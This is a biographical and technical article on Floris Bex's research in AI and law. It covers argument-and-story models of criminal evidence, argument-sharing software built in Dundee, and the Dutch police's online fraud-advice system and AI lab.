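# Floris Bex: from evidence theory in Groningen to AI for the Dutch police and courts

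## Groningen, 2005 to 2009: arguments and stories in criminal evidence

Floris Bex (born 1979) is a Dutch researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) and law. He is Professor of Innovation in AI and Law at Utrecht University, where he works in both the computing department and the law school. He is also scientific director of the National Police Lab AI, a research partnership between the Dutch police and universities, according to Utrecht University's *AI and Law must take each other seriously*. He specialises in argumentation theory, the study of how people reason for and against a claim. He has applied it to a theory of criminal evidence, software for linking arguments across websites, an online system that advises victims of internet fraud, and an AI aid for court staff who handle traffic-fine cases.

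His studies and posts, in order:

- 1998: starts a degree in Cognitive Artificial Intelligence at Utrecht University. He graduates in 2004, according to Utrecht University's *Making the Netherlands safer with artificial intelligence*.
- 2005: starts doctoral research in the law faculty of the University of Groningen.
- October 2009: receives his doctorate, then works as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Dundee in Scotland.
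- 2013: works at Groningen again, in the Department of Humanities Computing, the address that Bex and Bench-Capon (2013), in *Arguing with Stories*, give for him.
- 2014: joins the computer science department at Utrecht.
- 1 July 2018: becomes Professor of Data Science and the Judiciary at Tilburg University, a chair he holds until 2025.
- 1 March 2025: takes up his present chair at Utrecht.

In his inaugural lecture, *AI & Recht*, Bex (2026) recounts the moves of 1998, 2005 and 2014. Tilburg University's *Dr. Floris Bex appointed as Professor of Data Science and the Judiciary* (2018) reports the Dundee post and the Tilburg appointment, and Utrecht University's *Police and the judiciary should themselves take responsibility* reports his departure from Tilburg.

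### Arguments that can be defeated

In the 1980s AI researchers built expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as fixed rules, such as "if you have income, you owe tax on it". Doctors and lawyers turned out to do more than apply rules, and investors withdrew. According to Bex, researchers in AI and law still kept working on logic. They developed argumentation logics, formal systems that allow exceptions to rules and weigh arguments against each other.

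An argument in this sense is a chain of inferences from evidence or general knowledge to a conclusion. In *A Hybrid Formal Theory of Arguments, Stories and Criminal Evidence* (2010), Bex, van Koppen and colleagues give the example of Nicole Lammers, a witness in a Dutch shooting case, who testified that she remembered Danny Rijkbloem shooting her father. Two everyday rules connect her testimony to the conclusion that he did. The first is that what a witness testifies is presumably true, so Nicole does remember the shooting. The second is that what someone remembers presumably happened, so Rijkbloem shot her father. Both rules are defeasible, meaning that they normally hold but have exceptions, because witnesses can lie and memories can be wrong.

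An opponent can rebut this argument by arguing for the opposite conclusion, for instance from Rijkbloem's own testimony that he never shot Mr. Lammers. They can also undercut it by arguing that the inference fails here, perhaps because Nicole is lying to frame Rijkbloem. Undercutting only removes Nicole's testimony as a reason to think Rijkbloem guilty, without showing that he is innocent. In *Arguments, Stories and Evidence*, Bex and Verheij list questions that help a critic find such attacks. Was the witness in a position to know? Is the witness truthful, or biased? Is the statement internally consistent, plausible, and in line with what other witnesses say?

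Once someone has recorded which arguments defeat which, a program can compute which are "in" and which are "out". An argument is "in" if every argument that defeats it is "out", and it is "out" if at least one argument that is "in" defeats it. Nicole's testimony and Rijkbloem's denial rebut each other, so without further arguments neither wins and both count as defensible. If someone adds an argument that Nicole is a liar and it goes unanswered, her argument is overruled. The argument from Rijkbloem's denial then becomes justified, because the only argument that defeated it is now "out".

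### A doctoral place in a law faculty

Bex wrote his master's thesis on these logics. In 2003 he published an article on reasoning about evidence with the AI and law specialist Henry Prakken, the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, and Chris Reed, who later worked with Bex on argument software in Dundee. They used a formal argumentation logic to model the charts that the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore had drawn to trace reasoning from evidence to conclusion.

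Two years later Prakken, who had just become a part-time professor in Groningen, offered Bex a doctoral place there. He warned Bex that the place was in a law faculty where nobody worked on AI. Bex accepted, taught law students about legal databases and search engines, and attended lectures on criminal law.

Prakken and Peter van Koppen supervised Bex's thesis, *Evidence for a good story* (Bex, 2009), with Bart Verheij as co-supervisor. Prakken brought the logic of defeasible argument, on which he had published since the 1990s. Verheij, an AI researcher at Groningen, had designed software to help lawyers construct arguments. He had also compared argumentation logic with the theory of "anchored narratives", which Van Koppen, a legal psychologist, had put forward with two colleagues in 1993. According to that theory, a story about a crime is plausible when it rests on commonsense generalizations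 about how the world works.

The miscarriage of justice in the Schiedam park murder case made the project urgent. Serious errors by the police and prosecutors had put the wrong man in prison for more than four years. The case was widely reported at the time, and Van Koppen had written a book about it. Bex recalls that the researchers wanted to know whether logic and AI could better structure reasoning about evidence and so help prevent such errors.

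Bex received his doctorate on 29 October 2009. Springer published his doctoral work as a 292-page book, *Arguments, Stories and Criminal Evidence* (Bex, 2011). Its cases include a murder in the village of Anjum.

### How the hybrid theory works

When Bex began, there were two traditions. Legal theorists following Wigmore built arguments from each item of evidence. This is good for finding weak links, but it splits up the events of a crime and makes it hard to see the whole. Psychologists studied stories instead. Experiments by Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie suggested that jurors compare stories and choose the most coherent one that explains the most evidence. The danger is that people may choose a false story over the true one, because a coherent story can be persuasive even with little evidence behind it.

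In Bex's hybrid theory, stories explain the facts of a case, and arguments based on evidence support or attack the stories. Bex and colleagues distinguish the two by using two kinds of defeasible rule. An evidential rule runs from a sign to what it indicates. For example, if a witness says that something happened, that is evidence that it happened. A causal rule runs from cause to effect, such as the rule that being shot in the head causes death.

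A story is a sequence of events in which each event is either an assumption or follows from earlier events by a causal rule. The story explains a fact, such as that someone is dead, if it contains that fact and does not contradict itself. The fact must be supported by a justified argument from evidence, since there is no point in explaining something that may not have happened.

Reasoning back from an effect to a cause is a fallacy on its own, because a different cause could have had the same effect. It becomes reasonable when investigators set out several explanations and choose the best. They therefore need rival stories, which also guard against tunnel vision, the habit of following one hypothesis and neglecting the alternatives.

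Five counts then go into the comparison of two stories:

- Evidential support: the items of evidence that, through an argument, support an event or a causal link in the story.
- Evidential contradiction: the items of evidence that, through an argument, contradict an event or a causal link.
- Plausibility: the commonsense assumptions that support some part of the story.
- Implausibility: the commonsense assumptions that contradict some part of it.
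- Evidential gaps: the events that no evidence either supports or contradicts.

Only arguments that survive attack count, and those that merely tie count too.

The ranking starts with the evidence. A story is better if it has more support and no more contradiction than its rival, or less contradiction and at least as much support. If the two stories are equal on both counts, plausibility and implausibility decide in the same way. If they are still equal, the story with fewer gaps wins. Bex and colleagues put evidence ahead of plausibility to keep a good but false story from beating a true one.

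Gaps come last because every story has some. Bex and Verheij found such gaps in the court verdicts on the killing of Nadia van der V., whose landlord was convicted of her murder. Evidence supported many of the events, but at first nothing explained why a seemingly trivial disagreement about a washing machine led to a shooting.

### The Rijkbloem shooting

Nicole Lammers, the 20-year-old daughter of a baker, had lived with Danny Rijkbloem, 23, and left him under pressure from her parents. A few days later she and her parents went to his house to fetch her things. A quarrel turned into a scuffle, and a shot to the head killed her father.

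Two stories explain Mr. Lammers's death. In the prosecution's story, Rijkbloem pulled out a gun during the quarrel and shot him at close range. In Rijkbloem's story, Mrs. Lammers pulled out a gun. Rijkbloem struck her hand, the gun went off, and the bullet hit her husband.

Bex and colleagues find the evidence for the two stories equal in their simplified version of the case. A coroner's opinion on the cause of death supports both, and each has the testimony of one witness, Nicole for the prosecution and Rijkbloem for himself. They count no evidence against either. They therefore decide between the stories on general knowledge, which favours the prosecution. The premise that "people like Rijkbloem threaten with violence at the slightest provocation" supports the causal link between the quarrel and the drawn gun in the prosecution's story, and the premise that most women do not have guns counts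 against the defence.

The authors do not say who "people like Rijkbloem" are. They introduce him as a Surinamese man with a record of theft and robbery that began when he was 15. Elsewhere they mention a generalization that petty criminals often solve problems with violence, and they list the claim that people from Suriname are more prone to crime than native Dutch people as an example of what people believe. The premise could express either generalization. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a prejudice could therefore determine the conclusion about who fired the gun.

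The theory's defence against this is that the premise is explicit. It is one of the commonsense assumptions, which a critic may attack directly, whereas nobody can sensibly deny that a testimony took place. Bex and colleagues illustrate such an attack with a different generalization, that suspects are not trustworthy, which would undercut Rijkbloem's testimony simply because he is a suspect. They counter it with testimony from an expert in criminal psychology that suspects are no less trustworthy than other witnesses. A defence lawyer could call a similar expert on "people like Rijkbloem".

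This protection works only if somebody raises the objection, since an unchallenged assumption stands. The objection also has to win outright, because an argument that ties with an objection still counts as support. In this example, even an outright win would not save the defence, because the premise about women and guns still counts against its story. If that premise were also defeated, the stories would be ranked by their gaps, and the defence story has more events without evidence.

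### Problems with the count

The tally of evidence in the article does not fit what comes before it. A few pages earlier, Bex and colleagues give Rijkbloem's denial as their example of evidence that contradicts the prosecution's story. In the final comparison they write that no evidence contradicts either story. The result depends on how one repairs this:

| How one counts the testimonies | Prosecution's story | Defence story | Result |
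|---|---|---|---|
| As in the final tally | 2 for, 0 against | 2 for, 0 against | Tie; general knowledge favours the prosecution |
| Rijkbloem's denial also counts against the prosecution | 2 for, 1 against | 2 for, 0 against | Defence wins on evidence |
| Nicole's testimony also counts against the defence | 2 for, 1 against | 2 for, 1 against | Tie; general knowledge favours the prosecution |
| The denial counts against the prosecution but not for the defence | 2 for, 1 against | 1 for, 0 against | No ranking |

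The third row is probably closest to the intended reading, since it treats the two witnesses alike. It requires "Rijkbloem did not shoot" to be part of the defence story. The printed story does not include this, only the mother's gun going off, so the last row is correct if the definitions are read literally.

That last row also shows a fault in the ranking rule. If one story has three items of evidence for it and two against, and a rival has two for and none against, the first has more support but the second has less contradiction, so the rule ranks neither above the other. Plausibility can't decide between them, because the rule considers it only when the counts are equal. Bex and colleagues nevertheless call their ordering total, which means it should be able to compare every pair of stories. To make it total, they would need to specify how much contradiction a given amount of support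 can outweigh.

They warn against taking the numbers too seriously, because a count doesn't reflect that one highly credible and relevant item can be worth more than several items of slight relevance. They suggest treating the criteria as guidelines for a careful decision instead of hard rules. The model also has no standard of proof, and the best story available may still be too weak for a conviction. In their view, how strong a story must be is a legal question that no formal model can settle. The 2010 version also has no way to prefer one of two conflicting witnesses, although they expected this to be straightforward to add.

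In *Plausibility and Reasonable Doubt in the Simonshaven Case* (2019), the philosopher Marcello Di Bello argues that two related analyses of this later Dutch case lack a clear account of plausibility and therefore of reasonable doubt. Prakken's analysis is based on arguments, and the one by Van Koppen and Anne Ruth Mackor is based on scenarios. Di Bello was not criticizing Bex's own theory, but a count of commonsense premises is open to much the same objection.

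Van Koppen made the more basic objection that his colleagues' logic produced only simplified diagrams of how real people reason with evidence. He called these colleagues *schemabouwers*, "schema builders". Bex largely concedes the point in his inaugural lecture, where he says that a photograph can be open to several readings and that a testimony can contain nuances that do not fit a simple scheme.

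### The probabilistic alternative

A different school handles evidence with probabilities. Its main tool is the Bayesian network, a diagram of propositions with numbers for how strongly each depends on others. A computer can use the network to calculate how far the evidence raises or lowers the probability of guilt. The network directly represents the strength of evidence, which the hybrid theory's count leaves out.

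Bex and colleagues reply that nobody can properly build or understand a Bayesian network without in-depth knowledge of its probabilities and dependencies. They argue that a detective who used one would not know whether it expressed his or her own beliefs about the case, whereas stories and counterarguments need no mathematical training. This is a fair point about usability, which mattered because they designed the theory for crime analysts, but it does not show that the hybrid theory gives better answers.

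The collaborators later took different routes. In *Taking the dialectical stance in reasoning with evidence and proof*, Bex and Walton (2019) still present the hybrid approach in terms of argument and counterargument, not probability. Verheij (2019), in *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case With and Without Probabilities*, combines arguments, scenarios and probabilities in one formal model. Bex has also worked on connecting such reasoning with probability. In 2021 he published a method with Remi Wieten, Prakken and Silja Renooij for drawing up the graph of a Bayesian network.

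### What became of the theory

The theory developed alongside AVERS (Argument Visualization for Evidential Reasoning based on Stories), a software prototype that Susan van den Braak and Gerard Vreeswijk built for crime analysts. AVERS implemented the combination of causal stories and evidential arguments. Bex and colleagues report that tests of the prototype and informal contact with Dutch police teams influenced the theory.

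Bex says the ideas reached detectives and judges through course material for the police academy and contributions to new standards for how criminal courts explain their verdicts, rather than through software. He admits that complex criminal cases could not simply be handled with argumentation logic.

In 2016 he tried the theory outside criminal law. In *Evidence Assessment in Refugee Law with Stories and Arguments*, Bex and Bex-Reimert (2016) compared the theory with two sets of guidelines for judging whether an asylum seeker's account is credible, one from the European Asylum Support Office and one from an association of refugee law judges. They worked through the guidelines with an invented applicant, Adnan from Aleppo, and did not test the theory on real decisions.

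Much of the hybrid theory carried over to asylum cases. The guidelines call for consistency, plausibility and sufficient detail, and the theory has a counterpart for each. But it had no rules for the separate roles of the applicant and the official, who has a duty to investigate, and no standard of proof to match the "benefit of the doubt" that asylum law allows. It had also dealt almost entirely with past events, while an asylum decision depends on what would happen to the applicant if they returned.

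General knowledge caused problems here too. Bex and Bex-Reimert note that a Western official may doubt a woman who says she does not know where her husband has been for six months, although in some cultures a wife is not supposed to ask. The guidelines also never mention alternative stories, the theory's main safeguard against tunnel vision. Officials seldom have the material to build an alternative story, because the events took place in another country and they usually have little beyond the applicant's own account.

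## Dundee: software for linking arguments

Bex moved to Scotland shortly before he received his doctorate. He joined the Argumentation Research Group at the University of Dundee on 5 October 2009, according to *Floris Bex joins ARG* (2009), a post on the group's website. Chris Reed, his co-author on the 2003 article about Wigmore's charts, led the group.

Bex worked on Dialectical Argumentation Machines, a three-year project with £570,000 from the EPSRC, the British research council for engineering and the physical sciences. The Dundee group, now called ARG-tech, wanted the project to link dialogue with monologue, and to link the structured arguments that linguists study with the abstract arguments that mathematicians study.

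In a structured argument, the premises, steps and conclusion are visible. An abstract argument is a single point in a diagram, with arrows to the arguments it attacks. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced such diagrams in 1995. A program can compute from the diagram alone which arguments are "in" and which are "out", but someone first has to turn what people wrote into points and arrows. Bex's first task in Dundee was to explore the connection between written arguments and these diagrams, and how to display it on a screen.

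He stayed until 2012 and then took a lectureship at Groningen, according to ARG-tech's *People*. The two main articles from his Dundee work appeared in 2013.

### A shared format for arguments

By the mid-2000s researchers had written many programs for drawing and analysing arguments, but the programs could not read each other's files. In 2006 Chesñevar, McGinnis and colleagues, including Reed, named the lack of an agreed notation as one of the main barriers to practical argument software. They proposed a shared format, the Argument Interchange Format (AIF). Each program then needs a translation only to and from AIF, so ten programs need about ten translations, whereas translating directly between every pair would take about a hundred.

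The format represents a discussion as a graph, a set of nodes with arrows between them. In *On Logical Specifications of the Argument Interchange Format*, Bex, Modgil and colleagues (2013) define the nodes precisely. Information nodes contain statements. The other nodes contain the relations between statements, and there are three types:

- An inference node leads from one or more premises to exactly one conclusion.
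- A conflict node leads from one item to another item that it counts against. It works in one direction, so two statements that contradict each other need two conflict nodes.
- A preference node leads from a preferred item to a less preferred one.

Two statements can connect only through a node that records how they are related. This node can also name the pattern of reasoning involved. One such pattern is the argument from expert opinion, in which a statement is presumed true because an expert asserts it and it falls within their field. Bex and Reed (2011) point out that these patterns are defeasible, like the everyday rules of Bex's hybrid theory.

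Suppose that somebody writes online, "I should go to the beach today. It is sunny." One reader replies that the surf is dangerous, and another points out that the writer gets sunburn easily. The writer answers the first reader, "I am a strong swimmer." The statements come from an example by Bex, Modgil and colleagues, slightly shortened here. In the format, the exchange has nine nodes:

| Node | Type | Content |
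|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information | I should go to the beach today |
| 2 | Information | It is sunny today |
| 3 | Inference | From "sunny" (2) to "beach" (1) |
| 4 | Information | The surf is dangerous today |
| 5 | Conflict | From "surf" (4) to "beach" (1) |
| 6 | Information | I get sunburn easily |
| 7 | Conflict | From "sunburn" (6) to the inference (3) |
| 8 | Information | I am a strong swimmer |
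| 9 | Conflict | From "swimmer" (8) to the surf objection (5) |

The three conflicts have different targets. The surf counts against going to the beach. Sunburn counts against the inference from sunshine to going to the beach, since sunny weather is a poor reason for someone who burns to go. Being a strong swimmer makes the danger of the surf a weaker objection, even though the surf is just as dangerous.

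### From graph to logic

The format only records arguments. A program has to translate the graph into an argumentation logic to determine which claims survive. Bex, Prakken and Reed presented a first translation at a conference in Italy in 2010. For the 2013 article they worked with Sanjay Modgil, a computer scientist at King's College London. The logic they chose, ASPIC+, covers or closely approximates many other argumentation logics, so translating into it also connects the format to those.

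The translation has four steps:

1. Every statement that no arrow leads to becomes a premise. In the beach dispute these are the sunshine, the surf, the sunburn and the swimming.
2. Every inference node becomes a rule, here "if it is sunny today, then presumably I should go to the beach today".
3. Every conflict node makes one item the contrary of another.
4. Every preference node ranks one premise above another, or one rule above another.

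ASPIC+ then chains premises and rules into arguments and identifies the attacks between them. Besides rebutting a conclusion or undercutting an inference, an argument can undermine another by attacking one of its premises. An undercutting attack always succeeds. When two arguments reach contradictory conclusions, an attack fails if the argument under attack is stronger. The successful attacks become the arrows of an abstract graph like Dung's, and "in" and "out" are then computed as described for the Rijkbloem case.

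In the beach dispute, the writer's argument is out because the surf and sunburn objections both defeat it, and nothing defeats either objection.

ASPIC+ cannot express an objection to a conflict, so the translation leaves out node 9 and the writer's reply about swimming has no effect. Bex and colleagues suggest instead treating the dangerous surf as a reason for the opposite conclusion, "I should not go to the beach today", and the swimming as a reason to prefer going over not going. This requires an extended version of ASPIC+ in which people can argue about preferences as well as state them.

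Even this repair is incomplete. The article gives two methods for deciding which of two arguments is stronger, and both use only preferences between premises or between rules, so a preference between two conclusions, such as going and not going, has no effect. Somebody would have to restate the writer's reply as a preference for the rule about sunshine over the rule about surf, and one of the methods would also require a preference for the premise about sunshine over the premise about surf. The argument for the beach would still be rejected after that, because nobody has answered the point about sunburn.

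Who wins a debate also depends on the choice between the two methods, so the graph alone does not determine the winner. The "last-link" method compares the final defeasible steps of two arguments, and compares their premises only if neither has such a step. The "weakest-link" method compares all their defeasible steps and their premises, and the stronger argument has to win on both. Bex and colleagues give an example in which one argument wins under the last-link method but the two tie under the weakest-link method.

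They also prove that, for graphs without constructions such as node 9, translating into ASPIC+ and back returns the same graph, apart from the names of the nodes. The translation of these graphs therefore loses no information, though another logic might not accept the same claims. For graphs with such constructions, a person may first have to work out what the original author meant.

### The tools of the Argument Web

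In 2007 Reed, Iyad Rahwan and Fouad Zablith had proposed, in *Towards Large Scale Argumentation Support on the Semantic Web*, using the format for a "World Wide Argument Web" in which individuals would post their opinions in structured form. *Implementing the Argument Web* (2013) describes the first full prototype. Bex wrote it with Reed, John Lawrence and Mark Snaith for *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals.

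They start from the complaint that readers of online discussions can "like" a comment but not agree or disagree with it, so a funny picture of a president spreads further than a good argument about whom to vote for. Some websites, such as Debategraph, already let users build structured debates, but these sites did not share their arguments with one another.

Their example is the question "Should we invade Syria?", as people debated it in 2012. Ideally, somebody who asked it would find a press conference on YouTube, a newspaper column, a magazine article on military feasibility and a point from a radio debate, each marked as supporting or opposing an invasion. The column argued that Syria is not Iraq. From there, the reader could move on to a forum where one user dismissed the columnist as a "leftie" and another replied that Senator John McCain, who was no leftie, also favoured intervention.

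For this to work, every statement and link needs its own web address. The group stored the statements and links in AIFdb, a database that could import arguments from older diagramming programs such as Araucaria and Rationale. Users could browse the database as a diagram and click on a statement to show the arguments connected to it.

OVA (Online Visualization of Argument) let users select text on a web page, place it in a diagram, draw the links and save the result to the database. It suited students and trained analysts, who wanted to break down the arguments in somebody else's writing.

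The AnalysisWall was an 11-by-7-foot touchscreen that the group built to analyse debates as they happened. They tried it on *The Moral Maze*, a weekly 45-minute BBC radio debate on a moral issue. Stenographers transcribed the live broadcast, other staff cut the text into segments, and eight analysts at the wall worked out how the segments supported or opposed each other. The group wanted listeners to be able to respond to the arguments during the programme.

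Arvina was a program for live debate. Users could state their own reasons and ask each other "Do you agree?" or "Why do you think this is the case?" The conversation could follow a dialogue protocol, a set of rules for which replies may follow which statements. For instance, a protocol can require the other side to answer a "why" question with a reason. Users could also add software agents that stood in for people whose opinions were already in the database, such as the speakers on a past *Moral Maze*. When questioned, an agent answered with what that speaker had said on air. By October 2013 the group was preparing a version that accepted any protocol written in its specification language and saved new arguments during the debate, according to *New version of Arvina* (2013).

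ArguBlogging was the simplest tool and the first that the group aimed at non-specialists. *Get Argublogging!* (2012) announced its release on 12 April. A reader who found an opinion on a web page could open a small window and agree or disagree with it. The tool then posted the response to the reader's blog on Blogger or Tumblr and added it to the Argument Web, linked to the original opinion. The blog post usually had an "argue" button so the next reader could respond in the same way.

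People who wanted to know which claims survived could turn to TOAST, an online implementation of ASPIC+ that Snaith and Reed demonstrated in 2012.

### How much people used it

Bex and colleagues report tens of thousands of users worldwide, but that figure includes everyone who used compatible programs such as Rationale and Araucaria. A Rationale diagram entered the database only when somebody uploaded it, so the figure does not show how many people contributed. Bex and colleagues say fewer people used the group's own new tools, but give no number.

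The database held more than 11,000 argument components in seven languages, which made it the second-largest collection of its kind, after Debategraph. A component can be a single statement or link, so there were far fewer complete arguments; the article on the logical translation mentions around 2,000. The clearest evidence of use is that at least seven research projects in ten laboratories in France, Poland, Britain and the United States had worked with the infrastructure and the analysis tools.

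The stated goal was better public debate, but the article has no results on this. It suggests possible measures, such as the range of argument types people use, or whether they can agree on which arguments are best even when they disagree with them, but does not apply these measures to any debate.

The main obstacle was the labour of marking up arguments. A trained analyst could need weeks for a single hour of debate, which is why the AnalysisWall needed so many people. ArguBlogging avoided this work by having users label their own responses, but it captured only arguments made through the tool, and most online discussion took place elsewhere.

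Matching statements was also hard. A program cannot easily tell whether "the domineering Western aggressors invading Syria" and "Western liberating forces intervening in Syria" refer to the same thing, and people on opposite sides may deny that they do. Bex and colleagues proposed to let users argue about this as they would about any other claim. This is sensible for loaded descriptions, but the two discussions remain separate until somebody links them.

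### Argument mining and later work in Dundee

After Bex left, the group kept growing and continued to work with the BBC. In late 2012 it advertised for a researcher to study how the *Moral Maze* tools could help older listeners take part in online debate, and in June 2014 it became the Centre for Argument Technology. By 2017 research groups around the world were contributing software to the Argument Web, which hosted the largest publicly accessible collections of analysed arguments, according to *The Argument Web* (Reed, Budzynska and colleagues, 2017).

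Researchers can use the hand-analysed examples in those collections to train and test programs for argument mining, the automatic extraction of arguments from text. Argument mining also addresses the labour problem. The group took it up in a £1.1 million project with funding from the EPSRC and IBM. The BBC commissioned software from the group that went to 3,000 secondary schools and colleges in the UK. Jacky Visser of the University of Dundee describes this as the first large-scale public use of argument mining.

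More recent work in Dundee applies argumentation to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A computing lecturer there leads a Royal Society project for 2025 and 2026 on using argumentation to reduce "reasoning hallucinations" in these models, according to the lecturer's *About Me* page.

### What Bex took with him

Bex doesn't mention Dundee in his inaugural lecture, but two ideas from his years there return in his later research. One is that a computer can store an argument in a form that an argumentation logic can evaluate. He had mostly applied the logic in Groningen to cases researchers had analysed by hand, but in Dundee he helped define how a program could take anyone's arguments from a database and compute which ones hold.

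A program can also use the same structure to conduct a conversation. Arvina's underlying software kept track of whose turn it was and which moves the rules allowed. Bex, Modgil and colleagues also suggested that a logic could be used to guide people as they argue, for example by showing which argument a user must attack to rescue their main claim. In 2017 Bex and Bas Testerink, who developed rule-following chatbots in Bex's group at Utrecht, published specifications for argumentation dialogues. By then Bex was also working with the Dutch police on a system that questions people who think they have been defrauded.

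## Utrecht and the police: the fraud-report system and the National Police Lab AI

When Bex returned to Utrecht in 2014, many of his colleagues in computer science took pride in not doing AI and thought law was too soft a subject to take seriously. Bex found an ally in Ron Boelsma, an innovation broker at the Dutch police who expected AI to transform police work. Boelsma wanted systems that use expert knowledge and show their reasoning, rather than what he called "dumb AI", which predicts crime from correlations and gives no explanation. The argumentation logic from Bex's thesis suited his aim.

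After some smaller projects with students, they began their first large one, an online aid for people who think an online seller has cheated them. The police call it the Slimme Keuzehulp ("smart choice aid") and launched it on 26 September 2019.

The national police desk for internet fraud was then receiving about 42,000 reports a year. Gijs van der Linden of the desk told the Dutch trade publication Security Management that police employees found no crime in about 10,000 of these reports, almost a quarter, after studying them. For example, dozens of people reported a web shop that could not deliver the air conditioners it had sold during a heatwave because its supplier in China had let it down. The shop had broken its contracts but had not set out to deceive anyone. Its customers needed a legal help desk, and the new system could immediately refer them to one.

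### From a citizen's account to advice

A published report of a lecture, *Artificiële intelligentie in de praktijk* (Bex, 2019), explains the design:

1. The citizen describes what happened in their own words. Text classifiers, programs that sort sentences into categories, extract basic observations. Did the buyer pay? Did the product arrive? Has the seller broken off contact?
2. Legal rules turn these observations into arguments for or against the conclusion that this may be fraud.
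3. An algorithm checks whether any missing information could still change the conclusion. If so, the system asks for it.
4. Once nothing can change the conclusion, the citizen gets advice with the reasons for it.

Police staff labelled hundreds of sentences by hand to train the classifiers. For instance, "I paid 200" counts as a payment, and "I transferred nothing" does not. The program learns from these examples that "pay" and "transfer" usually indicate a payment, unless words such as "not" or "nothing" also appear. In 2019 it classified about 80% of sentences correctly as paid or not paid. It could still misclassify a sentence like "I was going to pay him".

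That figure may not apply to the system the public uses. Daphne Odekerken, who wrote her doctoral thesis at the police lab, writes in a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (edited by Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023) that the system's classifiers use regular expressions, text patterns that a programmer writes by hand. Testerink, Nieuwenhuizen and Bex write in *Wat doet het ertoe dat je een mens bent?* (2023) that only certain versions use machine learning.

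Bex and his colleagues wrote the legal rules by hand, using legislation, case law and police expertise. The main source is article 326 of the Dutch criminal code, on fraud. A simplified fragment has three rules:

- If the buyer paid, received nothing and was deceived, this may be fraud.
- If the website is fake, that is deception.
- If the seller has broken off contact, that is deception, unless the buyer could not be reached.

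The rules are defeasible, and the exception in the last one works like the undercutting attacks in Bex's theory of evidence.

### The undelivered phone

Suppose that someone orders a phone online, never receives it and hears nothing more from the seller. Under the three rules, the questioning could go as follows:

| What the system knows | Possible fraud? | Could an answer change this? | Next step |
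|---|---|---|---|
| No phone, no more contact | Not yet | Yes, if the buyer paid | Ask about payment |
| No phone, no more contact, buyer paid | Yes | Yes, if the buyer could not be reached | Ask "Were you reachable?" |
| No phone, no more contact, buyer paid and was reachable | Yes | No | Advise the buyer to report it |
| No phone, no more contact, buyer did not pay | No | No | Explain why this is not fraud |

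If the buyer answers "I did not pay", the system stops asking questions, because every argument for possible fraud in this fragment requires a payment. A fake website would still be evidence of deception, but deception alone is not enough to conclude that there is possible fraud. In Bex's example, the buyer receives the explanation that the product did not arrive and the seller broke off contact, but that there is no possible fraud because the buyer did not pay.

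Other answers can also make a question unnecessary. If the buyer has paid and the website is already known to be fake, it doesn't matter whether the buyer was reachable, because a fake website is enough to establish deception.

In 2023 the full system had 43 defeasible rules, seven possible conclusions and 30 facts it could ask about. It asks questions until all seven conclusions are settled.

### Computing when to stop

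Bex's group calls a conclusion stable when no further information could change its status. The simplest test is to try every combination of missing answers, but thirty independent yes-or-no facts already allow more than a billion combinations. Odekerken and her colleagues proved that testing for stability is coNP-complete, even for a version of the ASPIC+ logic without preferences. Computer scientists do not expect any method for such problems to be fast in every case.

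In 2022 Odekerken, Bex, AnneMarie Borg and Bas Testerink therefore published an approximation algorithm. It always identifies an unstable conclusion, but it sometimes labels a stable one as unstable. The system may then ask an unnecessary question, but it will not stop while an answer could still change the conclusion.

The system also has to choose a useful question. A fact is relevant if learning it could help make a conclusion stable, and the system asks about the first fact relevant to at least one of the seven conclusions. Identifying relevant facts is even harder in theory. In 2023 Odekerken and other colleagues published exact methods for both problems, using general-purpose software for solving logical constraints.

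Several people in Bex's group contributed to the system. Testerink worked on efficient questioning. Marijn Schraagen studied how to extract legally relevant information from the text of reports. Odekerken made reasoning with the logic faster and more accurate. Borg works on stability and studies how to present complex arguments more simply. In *Explaining Arguments at the Dutch National Police*, Borg and Bex (2021) argue that explanations help users understand a system and help experts verify that it works as intended.

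### Four requirements

Bex sets four requirements for police AI:

- Accurate: it makes as few mistakes as possible.
- Transparent: it can explain important decisions.
- Steerable: developers can find its mistakes and keep improving it.
- Efficient: it avoids unnecessary steps.

The hand-written rules make the system more transparent and easier to steer, because developers can read and change them. Stability helps with efficiency. Bex warned that people who face too many questions may give up and leave the police with an incomplete, unusable report. In 2019 he also described using reinforcement learning to train the system to choose its questions, rewarding it for reaching a conclusion quickly and penalizing it for asking many extra questions or losing the user.

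Accuracy depends heavily on the first step, because the logic cannot correct a misread sentence. If the classifier mistakes a payment for a non-payment, the questioning ends immediately with the wrong advice. The explanation offers some protection, since a person who reads "you did not pay" can see what went wrong.

Odekerken wrote in 2023 that hundreds of people had used the system every day since its launch. In March 2026 it was still on the police website, and Bex estimated that tens of thousands of people used it each year.

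### The National Police Lab AI

The project grew into a permanent partnership in 2019, when Bex, his colleagues and the police founded the National Police Lab AI, which Testerink and colleagues describe as the first police AI lab in the world. Its researchers work at both the police and a university. The lab started with six doctoral candidates and by March 2026 had more than twenty, many of whom had finished their theses.

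Utrecht University and the University of Amsterdam were founding partners of the National Police Lab AI, and Delft University of Technology probably joined later. Bex named all three as founding partners in 2026, but only Utrecht and Amsterdam in his 2019 lecture. Utrecht's page on the lab, *National Police Lab AI*, also lists only those two universities. The lab also has a page, *Police AI Lab*, on the website of ICAI, a Dutch network of AI labs, and that page now includes Delft. The Utrecht page lists two scientific directors, Bex and Marcel Worring of the University of Amsterdam.

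The lab's work now extends well beyond online fraud. One current project, AI4Intelligence, develops tools that search large collections of mixed data for evidence that can be used in court. Odekerken, who completed her thesis in 2025, applied her algorithms to three police tools besides the fraud-report system. Of these, a dashboard for identifying fraudulent web shops was in development in 2023, while a search system for types of crime and a flexible to-do list for officers were still proofs of concept.

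Other researchers work on machine-learning models, which are often "black boxes", meaning that even experts cannot easily see why they produce a given output. Marcel Robeer and Elize Herrewijnen develop ways to explain these outputs in ordinary language. The lab also built the Explabox, a tool that shows which factors influence a model. Testerink and colleagues give the example of a filter that searches messages from encrypted phones for death threats. The Explabox can show whether the filter treats English and Dutch messages differently.

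Joeri Peters takes an approach closer to Bex's earlier work. *Justifying black-box predictions with domain knowledge* (2025), by Peters, Bex and Prakken, combines machine learning with arguments based on knowledge of the field. These arguments can give a specialist reasons to accept or doubt a prediction, but they do not necessarily show how the model produced it.

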